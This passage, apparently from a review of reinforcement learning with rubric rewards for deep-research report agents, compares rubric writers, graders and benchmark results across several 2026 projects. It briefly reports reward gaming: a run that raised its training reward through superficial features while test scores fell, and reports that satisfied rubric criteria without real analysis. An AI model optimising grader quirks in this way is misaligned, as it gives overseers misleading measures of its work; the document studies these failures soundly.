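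Part of RL's gain came from better citations. The ScholarQA-CS2 score averages four measures, and two of them assess whether the cited passages are relevant and whether they support the claims that need support. RL raised these two measures by 25 and 20 points, which accounts for about 70% of the gain on that test and a quarter of the average gain over all four tests. Training had included a separate citation reward for nearly the same things.

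Shao and colleagues argue that the rubrics were nevertheless responsible for most of the improvement. They continued one run from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the citation reward, and the average score was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. But both versions had already trained with that reward for 650 steps, so the comparison can't show what it contributed early on. They also switched it back on for the last 650 steps of the main run because citation scores had fallen without it.

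### Training the rubric writer on human comparisons

In DR Tulu, language models wrote the criteria and gave the grades. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used human comparisons of reports to train the model that writes the rubrics. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, judged 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three judged each pair, and the majority decided. Many of the choices were close because weak reports had already been filtered out.

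The rubric writer produces a list of weighted criteria for each question. A grader then uses them to score both reports in a pair. If the report that the experts preferred gets the higher score, the writer's reward is 1; otherwise it is −1. A language model also rates the criteria, which adds a smaller reward, and badly formatted rubrics get a penalty. GRPO trains the writer on the total.

For comparison, Lv and colleagues also trained a model to write rubrics by SFT on rubrics from GPT-5. They then used each kind of rubric to train Tongyi DeepResearch with RL, and tested its reports on DeepResearch Bench.

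| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with the experts | Report score | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 41.8 | – |
| One general rubric, written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained by SFT | 59.6% | 43.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained by RL | 65.7% | 49.3 | +7.5 |

The SFT-trained writer did about as well as GPT-5, as expected of a model that copies GPT-5's rubrics. The RL-trained writer did better than both, but it had also learned from the experts' choices, which the SFT-trained writer never saw. Another writer, trained by RL with only a language model's opinion as the reward, agreed with the experts on 61.5% of pairs, so RL without the experts' comparisons added about 2 points and the comparisons added another 4. The test had only about 565 pairs, which gives each figure a standard error of 2 points. A fairer test of imitation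 would have fine-tuned a writer on sampled rubrics that had ranked the reports correctly.

Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit for the writer, but the real limit may be higher. If, for every pair of reports, 80% of all experts would prefer the same one, two experts would agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts 90% of the time.

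The last column of the table measures what RL added to Tongyi DeepResearch, which had already been through RL, so it doesn't compare RL with training on demonstrations alone. The jump from 1.6 to 7.5 points is surprisingly large for a rubric writer that agreed with experts only 5 or 6 points more often, and it comes from a single test of 100 questions. However, the same writer also helped in a simpler search procedure, where RL raised the score of Tongyi DeepResearch by 4.7 points and that of Qwen3-30B by 6.0.

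### Same model, different rubrics

Two other projects held the starting model and the amount of RL fixed and changed only the rubrics. Most developers start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a topic instead. A language model splits the topic into a tree of narrower and narrower sub-questions, keeping only those that documents in the collection can answer. From this tree, the model writes both the criteria and a research question that covers them.

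They first trained Qwen3-8B on 200 demonstrations from GPT-5.1. This SFT model averaged 60.8 on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu's SFT model, trained on 16,000 demonstrations, averaged slightly less, at 59.9. The teachers were different, and many of DR Tulu's demonstrations had short answers, but the result is further evidence that models need few demonstrations to learn to write long answers. RL then raised the average by 7.5 points, to 68.3.

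To find out how much the tree mattered, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the rubrics, training each version for 75 steps.

| Rubrics | Average after 75 steps | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Written from search results for the question | 63.3 | +2.5 |
| Written from the question alone | 64.8 | +4.0 |
| Written from the tree, unrevised | 65.6 | +4.8 |
| Written from the tree, then checked and revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 | +6.3 |

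With the same amount of RL, the best rubrics gave two and a half times the gain of the worst. The experiment somewhat favours the tree, because the questions were written to match the tree's criteria, and real users' questions come with no such tree. One result also conflicts with DR Tulu, in which Shao and colleagues ran a similar comparison over 500 steps and found that rubrics written from search results did slightly better than ones written from memory (56.7 to 55.6, from a starting average of 54.7). The differences are small in both studies, so it is unclear whether an initial search helps.

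A more direct test supports the tree. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name or a date. The tree's rubrics scored the original higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from search results. If a rubric gives both versions the same score, RL doesn't reward the model more for writing the true one.

Zhu and colleagues report that their model matches DR Tulu with about a thirteenth of the GPU-hours for RL. They compare it with DR Tulu after 1,900 steps, which averaged 68.2 on these three tests, but the finished DR Tulu averaged 69.8 after 4,000 steps. The reduction in GPU-hours is still large, though part of it may come from searching a local collection during training instead of the live web. Running RL for longer on the same 9,000 questions didn't help and could hurt, but doubling the number of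 questions raised their model's average to 69.4.

Mei and colleagues had a search agent research each question over several rounds, looking for facts, requirements and common mistakes, and then turn its notes into rubric criteria. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 demonstrations from a larger Qwen model, then applied RL with rubrics from different sources. Each round of RL used the same 1,000 questions.

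| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | LocalSearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL (SFT only) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| The model itself, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| The model itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 |
| Supplied with existing question sets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 |

After one round, the gain on ResearchQA ranged from 0.3 to 3.8 points, depending on the source of the rubrics. GPT-5's rubrics had 24 criteria on average, each about five words long, while the model's own first rubrics had ten longer ones. A rubric with many short criteria gives partial credit more often, which may be why training on GPT-5's rubrics led the model to cover more of a subject.

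A model that writes its own rubrics can also go wrong over time, because each newly trained model writes the rubrics for the next round, so any distortion carries over and grows. Mei and colleagues deliberately continued this for five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model. In the third round, the share of rewards at or near the minimum or maximum rose from 5% to 20%. In the fourth, the model's average score on research tasks fell to 22.7, from 51.3 earlier, and in the fifth, training broke down completely. They suggest treating a rise in the share of extreme rewards as a warning to stop, since it came one round before the scores collapsed.

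A weak grader is less of a problem if it stays fixed during training. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of DR Tulu's training with the original Qwen3-8B as both rubric writer and grader. The average score reached 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models, so most of the early gain did not depend on a stronger model's judgement. This fits the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

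### Graders in training and in testing

As with reward models, a fair test needs a different grader from the one used in training. In DR Tulu, GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training answers and ResearchQA, while Gemini models graded ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench, and GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench. RL raised scores by 7.2 points on ResearchQA and by 6.4 to 16.0 points on the other benchmarks, so there is no sign that the gain depended on the training grader. However, all the graders are language models applying criteria, so they may share some preferences.

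When Shao and colleagues started RL directly from Qwen3-8B, the model earned a higher training reward than the one that began with SFT, but it scored far lower on the tests and made many more tool calls. They suggest that the tests use different kinds of criteria and different graders from those used in training, and that when every attempt is poor, the grader's scores may depend on superficial features. Within a single run, reward and test scores usually rose together. The reward is therefore a reasonable measure of a run's progress, but a poor way to compare runs that started from different models.

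The search tools used in testing also matter. When Mei and colleagues tested DR Tulu with simulated search, most of its gain from RL disappeared. After RL, its ResearchQA score rose only from 66.7 to 67.1, and its DeepResearch Bench score fell from 39.8 to 35.5. Shao and colleagues had measured a rise from 39.0 to 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench. Mei and colleagues report that their simulated search gives results consistent with live search. RL may have adapted DR Tulu closely to its own tools, but the two groups' tests may also have differed in other ways.

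The main results of these four projects all come from language-model graders, even where people wrote or checked the criteria. StepFun also had people compare its model's reports with those of other systems on 70 tasks, without telling them which system had written which. The model won or tied 47 of the 70 comparisons with Google's Gemini DeepResearch. It has 32 billion parameters and was trained with extra pretraining on research skills such as planning and checking sources, then SFT, then RL with PPO. The rewards came from a smaller grader trained to reproduce a strong model's rubric scores.

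These comparisons don't show what RL contributed, because StepFun gives no scores for the model after SFT and before RL. StepFun shows that the reward rose during RL, but the experience with DR Tulu is a reason not to rely on that. StepFun tested the effect of removing only one stage, the extra pretraining. The full model won 30 comparisons against a version without that stage and lost 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

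StepFun's evaluators also found a problem that the rubric scores didn't reflect. Earlier versions of the model scored well on ResearchRubrics, a test with criteria written by experts, but their reports listed fragments of information instead of analysing them. The criteria covered whether each point was present, not whether the points formed an argument. When the developers told the model to use fewer lists and go deeper, it often stopped early and left things out. To fix this, StepFun changed the training data. It had the model turn its search notes into connected paragraphs, and kept a new report only if a language model judged it deeper and more logical than the old one, and no less complete.
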